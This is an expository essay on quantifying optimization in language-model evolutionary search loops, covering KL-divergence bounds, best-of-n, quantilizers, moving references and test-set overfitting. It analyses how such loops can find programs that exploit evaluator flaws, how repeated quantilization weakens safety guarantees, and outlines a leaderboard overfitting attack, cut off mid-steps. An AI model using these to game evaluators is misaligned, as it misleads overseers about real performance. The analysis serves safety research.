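A good starting program can improve results as much as selection does. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write controllers that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services. They ran each method ten times, with 64 proposals per run. Independent prompting generated all 64 programs from the task description, while evolution from scratch generated 16 that way and then made four edits in each of 12 generations.

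The table shows how the resulting controllers scored on 200 simulated signal patterns that the searches had not used. A reference policy that always knows the current signal quality scored 1.05.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompting | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Evolution from a basic rule | 0.529 | 0.219 |
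| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| Expert's rule, unchanged | 0.613 | – |

Evolution from scratch beat independent prompting by 0.17, or about two standard errors, so the lead is probably real. It may be smaller when both methods use the same number of tokens, because the edit prompts included the parent's code, its score and a summary of its behavior. Independent prompting improved little after the first few samples, which suggests that more samples would not have eliminated the lead, but 64 samples are few to judge from.

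Starting the loop from the basic rule added another 0.20, even though that rule scored slightly below zero on its own. The rule's code contained the relationship between signal quality and data speed, which the task description left out, so this version of the loop had information that independent prompting lacked.

A higher-scoring starting program does not always lead to a higher final score. On the signal patterns used during the search, a 40-line program that began at 0.204 evolved to 0.564 on average, while a 134-line program that began at 0.297 reached 0.394. The two programs also differed in structure and in the knowledge they contained, so length may not be the reason.

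Hints in the prompt can also make one search method look better than another. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with its usual prompt, which includes expert advice, and it reached its published result in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. Beck and colleagues found that removing the hints and starting code did not lower Hill Sampling's best score on circle packing but substantially hurt its performance on the minimum-overlap problem.

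The way a person sets up the problem can matter more than the choice of search method. On the original version of the uncertainty inequality, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimize and to allow a larger class of functions. All three methods reached 0.3482 on the new version with the same $20 budget.

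## How can the optimization in a multi-generation loop be measured?

An idealized loop that makes 100 children in each of 10 generations, and always breeds from the best, gains 25.1σ on average, where σ is the spread of scores from a single change. Depending on the definition, that loop applied between 46 and 460 bits of optimization. Most of the difference comes from whether its result is compared with a single random change or with ten random changes in a row. All these numbers are calculated from the earlier model, which assumes constant, normally distributed variation.

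### How unlikely is a result this good?

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure based on the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one achieved without any optimization. If that probability is p, the optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits. The measure requires a ranking of outcomes, but not numerical scores or knowledge of how the search worked.

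The obvious comparison for the ten-generation loop is a single draw from the base distribution, meaning one random change to the starting candidate. A normal draw lands 25.1σ or more above the mean with probability about 1 in 10^138, which is 460 bits. The loop made only 1,000 draws, but its equivalent n, the number of independent base draws needed to match it, is therefore near 10^138.

Beirami and colleagues' analysis of a method called rewind-and-repeat links this measure to KL divergence. The method draws outputs until one reaches a chosen score, then returns that one. If a share w of base outputs reach the score, the method needs 1/w draws on average, and its divergence from the base distribution is exactly ln(1/w). Yudkowsky's number is therefore the divergence of a search that redraws until an output scores at least as high as the loop's.

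They also show how to estimate ln(1/w), where w is the chance that a fresh draw matches the loop's score. If the first match comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), averaged over many repeats of the search, approaches ln(1/w). A developer can use this method whenever fresh draws sometimes match the loop's score. If none do, the data give only a lower limit on the optimization. For example, after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that w is below about 3 in 1,000, which means at least about 8.4 bits of optimization.

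Anything beyond that is extrapolation, because nobody can check whether a score distribution is still normal 25 standard deviations out. If real scores have a maximum that base draws never reach, the equivalent n is infinite. The earlier estimate that sampling would need more than 30,000 times as many attempts to catch up on the Heilbronn problem is also an extrapolated equivalent n, though a much less extreme one. Equivalent n also measures only the number of draws, not the tokens they use.

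Yudkowsky's measure counts some luck as optimization. A single unselected draw scores 1 nat (1.44 bits) on average, because the share of outcomes at least as good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the average of ln(1/share) is then 1. The winner of a batch of n averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats. For 100 draws that is 7.5 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 5.2 bits.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many trials the search made and how many of them ran in series. Another pointed out that climbing one smooth hill would score as high as finding the highest of many peaks. Yudkowsky replied that effort is a separate matter, since a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another. A later commenter distinguished power, which an observer can see from the result alone, from effort or pressure, which depends on the searcher.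 The 460 bits measure power and don't show how much of the result selection produced.

### Choosing what to compare the loop with

Ten random changes in a row spread the score more than one does, even without selection. To account for this, the loop can be compared with a neutral process, which runs the same ten generations but keeps a random child each time instead of the best. The neutral process's final score is the sum of ten independent steps, so its variance is 10σ² and its standard deviation is √10σ, or 3.16σ. The selected loop's 25.1σ is 7.9 of these standard deviations. A neutral run would do that well about once in 10^15 tries, which corresponds to 50 bits of optimization.

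Both numbers are correct, but they use different baselines. The 460 bits measure how unlikely the result would be for someone who only draws single changes, and the 50 bits measure what selection added to a process that would have made ten changes anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposed measures and makes the choice of baseline explicit by including a default distribution, which represents what would happen if nobody acted or if someone took a default action.

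Yudkowsky made a related point about human judgment. People don't see a solution as improbable when they find it obvious, so they give little credit for finding it. The weasel program's target is 133 bits away from random typing, but close to zero bits away for a language model that knows *Hamlet* and is asked for the line.

For a language-model loop, someone has to run the neutral process, because its behavior is hard to predict. A model's rewrites might improve a weak draft without selection, or gradually spoil a good one. The spread might also grow more slowly than √T over T generations if the model keeps returning to earlier structures, as it did in Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky's neutral chains.

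A neutral run takes little compute. It needs only one child per generation, so 100 neutral runs of ten generations use the same number of model calls as one run of the loop. Each neutral run also needs the evaluator only once, at the end.

### Adding up the divergence along a lineage

The KL divergence of a loop from its neutral process follows from the one-batch formula. Let y₁, …, y_T be the candidates that the loop keeps, with y₀ as the starting candidate. Given a parent y_{t−1}, the neutral process draws the next parent from the model's ordinary distribution, p(y_t | y_{t−1}). The loop draws it from the best-of-n version of that distribution, π(y_t | y_{t−1}). The probability of a whole lineage is the product of its steps, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two processes is a sum:

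ln[P(y₁, …, y_T) / Q(y₁, …, y_T)] = Σ ln[π(y_t | y_{t−1}) / p(y_t | y_{t−1})]

where P is the loop and Q is the neutral process. Averaging over the lineages that the loop produces turns the left side into the KL divergence between the two processes. Each term on the right becomes the divergence of a single batch, which is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Therefore

KL of the lineage ≤ T(ln n − (n−1)/n)

For 10 generations of 100 children, the bound is 36 nats, or 52 bits. The loop reaches it exactly in the normal model, because no two children tie. The derivation assumes that each generation's children are independent draws given their parent, and that the evaluator influences them only through the choice of that parent. It does not require normal scores, high heritability or an accurate evaluator.

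The final candidate's divergence cannot exceed that of the lineage that contains it. In the normal model, the loop's final scores average 25.1σ with a standard deviation of 1.36σ, and their divergence from neutral final scores is 32 nats, or 46 bits. The lineage's other 4 nats come from the path, because a neutral run that happened to reach 25.1σ would have taken more uneven steps than the selected loop does.

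| Measure | Compared with one base draw | Compared with a neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of scoring as high | 460 bits | 50 bits |
| KL divergence of the final score | 454 bits | 46 bits |
| KL divergence of the whole lineage | – | 52 bits |

The bound on the average gain from a given divergence, √(2 × variance × KL), applies when the variance and the divergence refer to the same distribution, so the two columns can't be mixed. With the neutral process's variance of 10σ², 36 nats allow a gain of up to 26.9σ, and the loop achieves 93% of that. Combining the same 36 nats with the variance of a single draw would give a limit of only 8.5σ, about a third of the loop's actual gain. That limit is wrong because the loop's divergence from single draws is more than 314 nats, which is enough for 25.1σ.

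Each generation adds a constant amount to the neutral variance and a constant amount to the divergence, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under repeated distillation, the divergence grows but the reference spread stays fixed, so the bound grows only with the square root of the number of generations. The next table applies the lineage formula to four ways of dividing 1,000 draws.

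| Generations × draws | Gain | Neutral spread | KL of the lineage | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 3.24σ | 1σ | 8.5 bits | 3.44σ |
| 10 × 100 | 25.1σ | 3.16σ | 52 bits | 26.9σ |
| 100 × 10 | 154σ | 10σ | 202 bits | 167σ |
| 500 × 2 | 282σ | 22.4σ | 139 bits | 311σ |

The loop with 500 generations gains the most, although the one with 100 generations diverges further from its neutral process. More generations widen the spread of scores under the neutral process, so each bit of selection raises the score more. Bits alone are therefore a poor way to rank loops of different lengths by how much they raised the score.

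### Selection block by block

Beirami and colleagues prove that the same kind of sum applies to block-by-block selection with n candidates per block. The divergence of the finished text from the base model is at most the expected number of blocks times (ln n − (n−1)/n). They bound the divergence of the first block, add the divergence of everything after it, and repeat the argument until the text ends. They use the expected number of blocks because texts vary in length, and selection may favor longer or shorter ones. The bound holds however the evaluator scores unfinished text.

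Suppose an answer has 450 tokens and the model chooses among eight candidates for each block of 100. That makes five choices, the last for a block of 50, and a divergence of up to 6.0 nats. A single batch would need about 1,100 complete answers to have the same bound, yet the block method generates only as many tokens as eight complete answers. Beirami and colleagues describe the effective n as growing exponentially with the number of blocks while the divergence grows linearly. They cite earlier work in which block-by-block selection generally reached a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller. That reduction is much smaller than the calculation allows, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the divergence and does not cover the reward.

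Block-by-block selection avoids the problem of choosing a reference. If a random candidate is kept for every block, the result is an ordinary sample from the model, so the neutral process and the base distribution are the same. The finished text also contains every selected block, whereas a program-search loop discards its intermediate programs. The sum therefore bounds the text's divergence from the base model, but in a program-search loop it bounds only the divergence from the neutral process.

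The theorem also covers diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce an image. In *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), the model runs each block of steps N times from the current noisy image. It predicts the clean image each run would lead to, scores the predictions, and continues from the run with the best score. If one block covers all the steps, this is ordinary best-of-N.

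Singh and colleagues could compare the methods' KL divergences only on a small problem, where the model generated points in a plane from three overlapping clusters and the reward favored a spot well outside them. Block-by-block selection reached a high reward with a much smaller N than best-of-N needed. For real images, they found the divergence intractable to compute, so they measured the statistical difference between two sets of images instead. The theorem's upper limit can still be calculated in that case, because it depends only on N and the number of blocks.

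### The most that one choice can convey

The neutral process keeps each of n children with probability 1/n. No selection rule can keep a child with probability above 1, so selection makes any outcome at most n times as likely as under the neutral process and adds at most log₂ n bits. With 100 children, the limit is 6.6 bits per generation, or 66 bits over ten generations. It applies to every way of choosing one child, including random choices weighted by score, and also when the model writes all the children in one response and they are not independent. If the parent competes with its children, there are n + 1 candidates and the limit is log₂(n + 1).

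Best-of-100 adds only 5.2 bits per generation to the lineage, because the lineage includes only the winners. The other 1.4 bits come from the 99 losers, which in the loop all scored below the candidate that was kept. This is rarely true when the kept candidate is chosen at random.

Counting choices gives a much looser limit for loops that keep an archive. Suppose a loop writes 1,000 programs one at a time and can choose each one's parent from all the programs written so far. The maximum information in those choices adds up to about 8,500 bits. Most of the choices concern lines of descent that die out, so this total is a poor guide to how much selection changed the winning program.

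The ceiling can fail if the evaluator gives written feedback. In a weasel program that makes one child per generation, selection contributes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But if the evaluator's comment on the first child included the target phrase, a language model could copy it into the second, and the search would gain 133 bits in one generation. In a less extreme case, an evaluator that picks one of a million equally plausible comments can add up to 20 bits, as much as choosing the best of 100 children three times.

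Many real loops have such a channel. Mind Evolution gives its model descriptions of each plan's faults, and AlphaEvolve includes past programs' scores in its prompts. Even FunSearch orders the two programs in its prompt by score, which can give the model one more bit of information than the choice of programs does.

One solution is to keep the feedback in the neutral process, so that the model still reads comments on its parent but the loop chooses the parent at random. The lineage formula then holds again if each comment depends only on the parent. It measures what selection added to a process that already had feedback. Measuring the contribution of the feedback as well would require a neutral process that omits the comments or replaces them with comments on unrelated candidates.

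### Information and speed limits in biology

Geneticists have long tried to measure how much information natural selection adds to a genome. In 1961, Motoo Kimura considered an allele, or version of a gene, that spreads from a frequency of p until every individual carries it. He calculated the information gained as log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 10 bits for an allele that starts at a frequency of one in a thousand.

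J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed for an allele to take over does not depend on how strongly selection favors it, and Kimura pointed out that this number equals the information gained. De Vladar and Barton (2011) explain in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that the relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when individuals exchange genes. An asexual population can gain at most about one unit of information per generation. For example, if only half of each generation reproduces, a type can at most double its share, a gain of one bit. With sexual reproduction and selection that keeps only individuals above a cutoff, the maximum grows with the square root of the number of genes, because mating can combine favorable alleles from different individuals.

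R. P. Worden called such a limit "a speed limit for evolution" in a 1995 paper, and MacKay and Barton later studied it too. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) derive a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information as the KL divergence between a population evolving under selection and the same population evolving neutrally. This information can grow in one generation by at most kN times the average cost of selection, where N is the population size and k is the number of parents chosen by selection for each offspring. The cost reflects how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are, and it cannot exceed the variance in relative fitness. Like the total for a loop with an archive, kN counts every choice of a parent.

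*A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* (2015) reaches a related conclusion for traits that depend on many genes. It argues that the variance in fitness due to genes with additive effects should limit how fast this divergence can grow.

The lineage sum has a close counterpart in the work of Hledík and colleagues, who split the divergence of a population's entire history in two ways. The divergence equals the initial information plus what selection adds in each generation, or the final information plus selection's effect on the paths that led there. In the ten-generation loop, the first split gives 36 nats from ten selections, and the second gives 32 nats in the final score plus 4 in the path.

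They also show that a population's traits cannot contain more information than its genomes do, so measuring a trait gives a lower limit on the information in the genome. Similarly, in a loop, the divergence of the final scores gives a lower limit on the final program's divergence from the neutral process, and the lineage sum gives an upper limit. In the example, the program's divergence must be between 46 and 52 bits. For a real loop the lower limit would be much weaker, because 1,000 neutral runs that all fall short can establish only about 8 bits.

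Peck and Waxman reject both Kimura's measure and this KL divergence as measures of the information that selection creates. If only two genotypes are possible, identifying the fitter one takes one yes-or-no answer, or one bit. Yet if the fitter genotype has a one-in-a-thousand chance under neutrality and selection makes it certain, the divergence is about 10 bits. They also object that the divergence depends on the neutral distribution, so a change in mutation rates can alter it greatly even when mutation is too rare to affect how the population evolves.

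These objections matter less for search loops, where the aim is to measure how much selection was needed. If a model answers "yes" once in a thousand tries, making it always answer "yes" takes about 10 bits of selection, even though the answer itself contains only one. The neutral distribution of a search loop depends on the model's tendencies, which largely determine how hard it is to find a good output.

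Peck and Waxman's objection about local peaks is harder to dismiss. In their example, a genome has 5 million sites with maximal interaction, and selection stops after about 17 improvements. If evolution always led to the same peak, the KL divergence from a neutral distribution in which all genomes are equally likely would be 10 million bits, even if many other peaks were higher. Measuring the divergence from a neutral process with the same starting point and length as the search avoids this inflated figure, because each choice then adds at most log₂ n bits. For the ten-generation loop, the divergence cannot exceed 66 bits whatever the outcome, but it still does not distinguish a high peak from a low one.

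Their alternative, reproductive information, does make that distinction. It is the average number of bits saved in describing an organism when fitter types get shorter codes. Peck and Waxman prove that it is always within four bits of log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as the one observed. This expression has the same form as Yudkowsky's measure with every type weighted equally. For a typical peak in the 5-million-site genome, log₂(Ω/Q) would be about 24 bits, since roughly one genome in 15 million is at least as fit. With two possible types, log₂(Ω/Q) is at most one bit, so reproductive information is at most five.

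Calculating it requires knowing how all the possible types rank. Just ten sites in a genome allow more than a million combinations, so Peck and Waxman suggest working with physical traits or short stretches of DNA instead. In a program-search loop, even a language model's unselected first draft would also receive an enormous score, because hardly any random strings of characters are working programs. Weighting programs by how often the neutral process produces them removes that credit and gives the 50 bits calculated earlier for the ten-generation loop.

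## Why do bounds for one round understate a loop?

Suppose a developer worries about one class of outputs, such as programs that exploit a flaw in the evaluator, and each draw from the base distribution falls in that class with probability p. Best-of-n can return such an output only if at least one of the n draws is in the class, so the probability is at most n·p, the sum of the chances for each draw. If p is one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns an exploit with probability at most one in 1,000. This bound holds even if the evaluator gives every exploit the highest possible score.

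Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output as Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ, assuming no two outputs share a score. Here p is the output's base probability, and F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than that output. Sessa and colleagues write the same probability as p times two factors. The first is at most 1 and shrinks quickly for low-ranked outputs. The second lies between 1 and n and corrects for repeated draws. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by nearly n only if the output ranks near the top and rarely appears twice in a batch, as is the case for a rare exploit that fools the evaluator completely.

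### From n to n^T

The limit of log₂ n bits per choice leads to the corresponding bound for a loop. One generation of selection makes any outcome at most n times as likely as under the neutral process, which keeps a random child. The probability of a whole lineage is the product of its steps, so T generations of selection can make any lineage at most n^T times as likely as it would be without selection. Adding up all the lineages that end in the feared class gives

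P(class) ≤ n^T × Q(class)

where P is the probability under the loop and Q is the probability under the neutral process. As with the limit on bits, the children need not be independent, but written feedback from the evaluator can break the bound.

For ten generations of 100 candidates, the correct factor is 10^20, while treating the loop's n·T evaluations as one large batch gives only 1,000. The batch calculation correctly assumes that the chance of at least one candidate being an exploit is at most the sum of the candidates' separate chances. But it also assumes that each of those chances equals p, which is no longer true after the first generation, because every new candidate starts from a parent that selection has already favored.

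If the parent competes with its children, the loop chooses among n + 1 candidates, and the factor rises from n^T to (n + 1)^T. With 100 children and ten generations, this increase is only about 10%. With one child per generation, a loop that always accepts the child applies no selection and has a factor of 1, but letting it keep the parent raises the factor to 2^T. The neutral process must then also choose at random among all n + 1 candidates, so with one child it keeps the parent half the time.

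Block-by-block selection can make a finished text at most n^T times as likely as it is under the base model. In the earlier example, with eight candidates for each of five blocks, that limit is 8^5, or 32,768.

### An exploit that takes four changes

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that fooling the evaluator takes four successive changes to a program, and a new candidate has a 1-in-100 chance of making each one. It also keeps any changes its parent already has.

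Best-of-n finds the exploit only if a single draw makes all four changes, which happens with probability 10^−8. Best-of-400 therefore finds it with probability at most 4 × 10^−6, or one in 250,000.

Four generations of 100 also produce 400 candidates. If every change raises the score enough to win, the loop succeeds when each generation includes at least one child with the next change. The chance of that in one generation is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the chance of four successes in a row is about 16%. That is about 40,000 times the limit for best-of-400. (Allowing one child to make two changes at once would raise it slightly.)

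The later candidates account for the difference. In 25% of runs, the parent of the fourth generation already has three of the changes. Averaged over all runs, each child in that generation therefore completes the exploit with probability 0.25%, compared with 0.000001% for a draw from the base distribution. Adding up the chances of the 100 children gives 25%, a correct upper limit on the true probability of 16%.

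If only the last change raises the score, selection doesn't favor the first three, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of being in the child that the loop keeps. The loop then finds the exploit with probability 0.01³ × 0.63, or about 6 × 10^−7, roughly a sixth of the limit for best-of-400. The table shows the cases in between, assuming that changes that don't raise the score don't lower it either.

| Changes that raise the score | Chance that four generations of 100 find the exploit |
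|---|---|
| All four | 16% |
| Three | 0.25% |
| Two | 4 × 10^−5 |
| Only the last | 6 × 10^−7 |
| None | 10^−8 |

The loop is more likely than best-of-400 to find the exploit if at least two of the four changes raise the score. But if one of the changes lowers the score, the loop will almost never keep it, because all 100 children would have to make that change in the same generation. Best-of-400 avoids this problem because it never scores the intermediate programs.

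More generations also help the loop far more than more draws help best-of-n. When every change raises the score, eight generations of 100 find the exploit 87% of the time, because the loop can now succeed even if four generations make no progress. Best-of-800 finds it with probability at most 8 × 10^−6. Part of the loop's improvement arises because the neutral process is also about 68 times as likely to make all four changes in eight generations as in four. Someone who used the original 10^−8 for the longer loop would therefore have the wrong starting probability as well as the wrong factor.

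An exploit that raises the score a little at first and more as it grows, such as violating a constraint only in the gaps between the points the evaluator checks, resembles the top row of the table. An exploit that does not raise the score until it is complete resembles the row where only the last change counts. The number of evaluations does not distinguish the two cases.

### Repeated quantilization

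Quantilizers are meant to limit this kind of risk, but their guarantee weakens in the same way when they run repeatedly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. In one of MIRI's examples, a system meant to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common. A quantilizer is less likely than a maximizer to do this if the base distribution gives such a plan a low probability.

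The guarantee follows from a limit on probabilities. Choosing at random from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If c(a) is the cost of action a, and costs are never negative, then

expected cost = Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)·c(a)

where P is the quantilizer's distribution and γ is the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer thus has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are costly, only that the base distribution rarely takes them.

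MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. Any such strategy can give each action at most 1/q times its base probability, because all of the cost might lie in that one action. A quantilizer gets the highest utility possible under that limit because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer have the same limit, a factor of 100. For normally distributed scores, the quantilizer gains 2.67σ on average and best-of-100 gains 2.51σ. The quantilizer also has a higher KL divergence, 4.6 nats compared with 3.6, so which method looks better depends on whether the designer cares more about worst-case cost or average divergence. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random output from the top 1/M of a large batch, which is approximately a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

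Selection makes each step of a lineage at most 1/q times as likely as under the neutral process. These factors multiply over T rounds, so the limit on expected cost is q^−T times the neutral process's expected cost. With q = 0.01, ten rounds allow a factor of 10^20, the same as ten generations of best-of-100. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

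For example, an agent might pick a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds, with all numbers equally likely under the base distribution, and get the sum as its utility. A 0.1-quantilizer that acts separately in each round always picks two numbers above 0.9. Such pairs make up only 1% of the base distribution, so if they cause all the harm, expected harm is 100 times as high as under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer that treated the pair as one decision would choose from the top 10% of sums, and expected harm could be at most 10 times as high. Its average utility would also be lower, at about 1.70 instead of 1.90.

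The factor does not grow if the harm from each round is separate and the total is the sum. Each round of a 0.1-quantilizer then does at most ten times its base amount of harm, and the same bound holds for the total. Separate harm could be a reasonable assumption for a system that answers unrelated questions, but it fits a search loop badly, because the harm comes from the combined effect of successive changes. Suppose an exploit needs a particular choice at each of 20 steps, and the base distribution makes each choice half the time. Selection can make the exploit certain by doubling the probability of each choice, which raises the probability of the whole sequence from about one in a million to 1.

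This also weakens one of MIRI's arguments for quantilizers. An agent that only needs a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. That protection is strongest when delegation is a single decision. If an agent could end up delegating through a series of ordinary-looking steps, the limit on each step would provide a much weaker limit on the whole series.

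The outcome of even one round depends heavily on the base distribution. Taylor also found that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. If the base distribution's large benefits normally cancel its large harms, a quantilizer might multiply only the harms. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but the result about repetition is still useful for practical systems because it covers any selection rule that limits how much each round can raise a probability.

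### Measuring from a reference that moves

If a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best outputs and measures KL divergence from the previous round's model, every round can look safe while the model moves far from the original.

Repeated best-of-2 with perfect distillation shows how large the error can be. Each round's model diverges from the previous round's by ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats. After M rounds, the model diverges from the original by M ln 2 − 1 + 2^−M nats, because M rounds are equivalent to best-of-2^M from the original. These figures are calculated on the assumption that exact repeats are negligible.

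| Rounds | KL from previous model (nats) | Sum over rounds (nats) | KL from original model (nats) | Largest rise in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 2.50 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.93 | 5.93 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.19 | 3.86 | 12.86 | About 1 million times |

Adding up the divergences from each round still understates the total, and after ten rounds the sum is only a third of the true divergence. The logarithm of the total change in an output's probability is the sum of the logarithms from each round, but the KL divergence from the original model averages that sum over the final model's outputs. Those outputs rank near the top of every earlier model's distribution, where each round nearly doubled the probability, adding close to ln 2 (0.69 nats). The divergence measured in an early round averages over that round's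 own outputs, many of which rank lower and gained less. The sum is correct for a program-search lineage, however, because the neutral process has a matching step for every generation, and each step's average covers the candidates that the loop kept at that step.

A penalty on KL divergence has the same problem. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is the policy that maximizes the average logarithm of an output's rank, minus 1/(N − 1) times the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty therefore has a strength of 1 for best-of-2. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, for which the penalty on divergence from the original model has a strength of only 1/1,023. A developer who read only the settings for each round would see a penalty about a thousand times stronger than the one that describes the final result.

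Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves similarly. If the penalty has strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of an output with reward r by e^(r/β), up to normalization. Running T rounds, each with the previous round's model as its reference, multiplies the original probability by e^(Tr/β), exactly as a single round with penalty β/T would. If rewards are normally distributed, a round that raises the average by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from that round's reference. Ten such rounds raise the average by ten standard deviations and give a divergence of 50 nats from the original model, although the divergences of the separate rounds add up to only 5 nats.

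Sessa and colleagues use a moving reference in J-BOND, their practical version of repeated best-of-2. After each training step, the reference model's weights move a small fraction of the way (2% in one test) toward those of the model in training. An optional penalty discourages the model from moving far from this reference. On Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, the reward kept rising during training, and the divergence from the original model rose roughly linearly. In tests on a smaller Gemma model, a stronger penalty slowed the divergence and improved the trade-off between reward and divergence.

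The researchers avoided the moving-reference error by measuring divergence from the original model. They see it as an advantage that nobody has to fix the amount of regularization in advance. The drawback is that the total amount of optimization depends on when someone stops the training. A developer can track this total by saving the original model and comparing the probabilities that the original and current models give to the current model's outputs.

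### What the bounds are still good for

The one-round bounds are correct for selection from one batch drawn from a fixed distribution. A developer who runs best-of-1,000 can rely on n·p if the estimate of p is sound. It is a mistake to apply the bound to a loop by setting n to the total number of evaluations. Using that total to place a loop on Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve would also mislead, since 1,000 independent draws correspond to 5.9 nats, while ten generations of 100 diverge from their neutral process by 36 nats.

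The n^T bound is valid for the loop and can be informative when the loop is short. If the neutral process produces an exploit once in a million runs, two generations of ten children each produce one at most once in 10,000 runs. But with 100 children per generation, the bound for an exploit with a neutral probability of 10^−8 reaches 100% after four generations. In the four-change example, the bound is therefore consistent with every result in the table, from 16% down to 10^−8. The KL divergence of the lineage gives a slightly tighter bound of about 81%, which is still too loose to distinguish the cases.

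In image generation, the bound can become so large that it is uninformative. Singh and colleagues generate images in 500 denoising steps, so choosing between two candidates at every step would permit a factor of 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. Yet on their small problem with points in a plane, block-by-block selection gave the best trade-off between reward and divergence of the methods they compared. A huge bound is therefore weak evidence that a loop has moved far from its base distribution.

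A more useful estimate requires knowing which steps lead to the exploit, how often children make each one, and whether the score rewards it. A developer could sample children from the parents that the loop visits and count how many move closer to a known exploit. If a share s of them do, a generation of n independent children contains at least one such child with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. This only works for exploits that someone has thought of. Although n·p and n^T apply to any class of outputs, nobody can estimate the base probability of a class they can't describe, so they can only assume that it is small.

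If keeping the one-round guarantee matters more than getting the highest score, a developer can run many neutral lineages and select only among their final outputs. In the four-change example, 100 neutral runs of four generations take 400 model calls, the same as the loop, and the best final output is an exploit with probability at most 100 × 10^−8, or one in a million. However, the score improves less than it would with selection in every generation. In the model with constant, normally distributed variation, the best of 100 neutral runs of ten generations gains 7.9σ with 1,000 calls, compared with 25.1σ from selecting in every generation and 3.24σ from a single batch of 1,000.

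## How quickly does repeated selection overfit a fixed test set?

A search can overfit a limited test set even if the evaluator measures exactly what the designers want. Suppose the evaluator runs each classifier on m labeled examples and reports the share it gets right. Averaged over all the samples the designers might have drawn, a classifier's score equals its accuracy on new data. On any one sample, the score will be somewhat too high or too low, and a search that keeps high scorers favors classifiers whose scores are too high. The amount of overfitting is the winner's score minus its accuracy on new data.

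Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that one candidate's score on m test examples misses its true accuracy by more than ε at 2e^(−2ε²m). If a developer fixes k candidates before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one misses by more than ε is at most k times this bound. The worst error is therefore around √(ln k / 2m). With 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and 2.6 points for a million.

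This argument fails if earlier scores influence later candidates, because the candidates then depend on the same examples used to score them. The error can be on the order of √(k/m), which is about 0.3 in this example.

### Counting the possible histories

The √(k/m) rate comes from counting every candidate the search could have ended with, not only the ones it submitted. If a search can receive H different sequences of feedback, it can end with at most H different candidates. These can be treated as fixed in advance, so ln H replaces ln k in the bound. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a theorem of this kind from earlier work on adaptive data analysis. If each of k submissions gets a yes-or-no answer, there are 2^k possible feedback sequences and the bound is √(k ln 2 / 2m), or 0.19 for 1,000 submissions.

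A loop that uses its scores only to choose each generation's parent gets less feedback than that. With n children in each of T generations, there are n^T possible histories, and selection can multiply a lineage's probability by at most the same number. The bound on the error is then √(T ln n / 2m). The table shows this bound calculated for four ways of scoring 1,000 candidates on 10,000 examples, leaving out a small term for the confidence level.

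| Generations × children | Possible histories | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 10^3 | 0.019 |
| 10 × 100 | 10^20 | 0.048 |
| 100 × 10 | 10^100 | 0.107 |
| 500 × 2 | 3 × 10^150 | 0.132 |

The longer loops can overfit more with the same number of evaluations, but these are upper bounds, and a real loop may overfit far less. Like the earlier limit on selection, the bounds no longer hold if the loop also puts numerical scores in its prompts. They also don't hold if the language model saw the test data during training.

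### An attack on a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to overfit a test set without building a classifier. Their setting is Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predicted labels for the test examples and a public leaderboard scores each submission on some of those examples. With yes-or-no labels, the attack works as follows.

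1. Submit k random lists of labels.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
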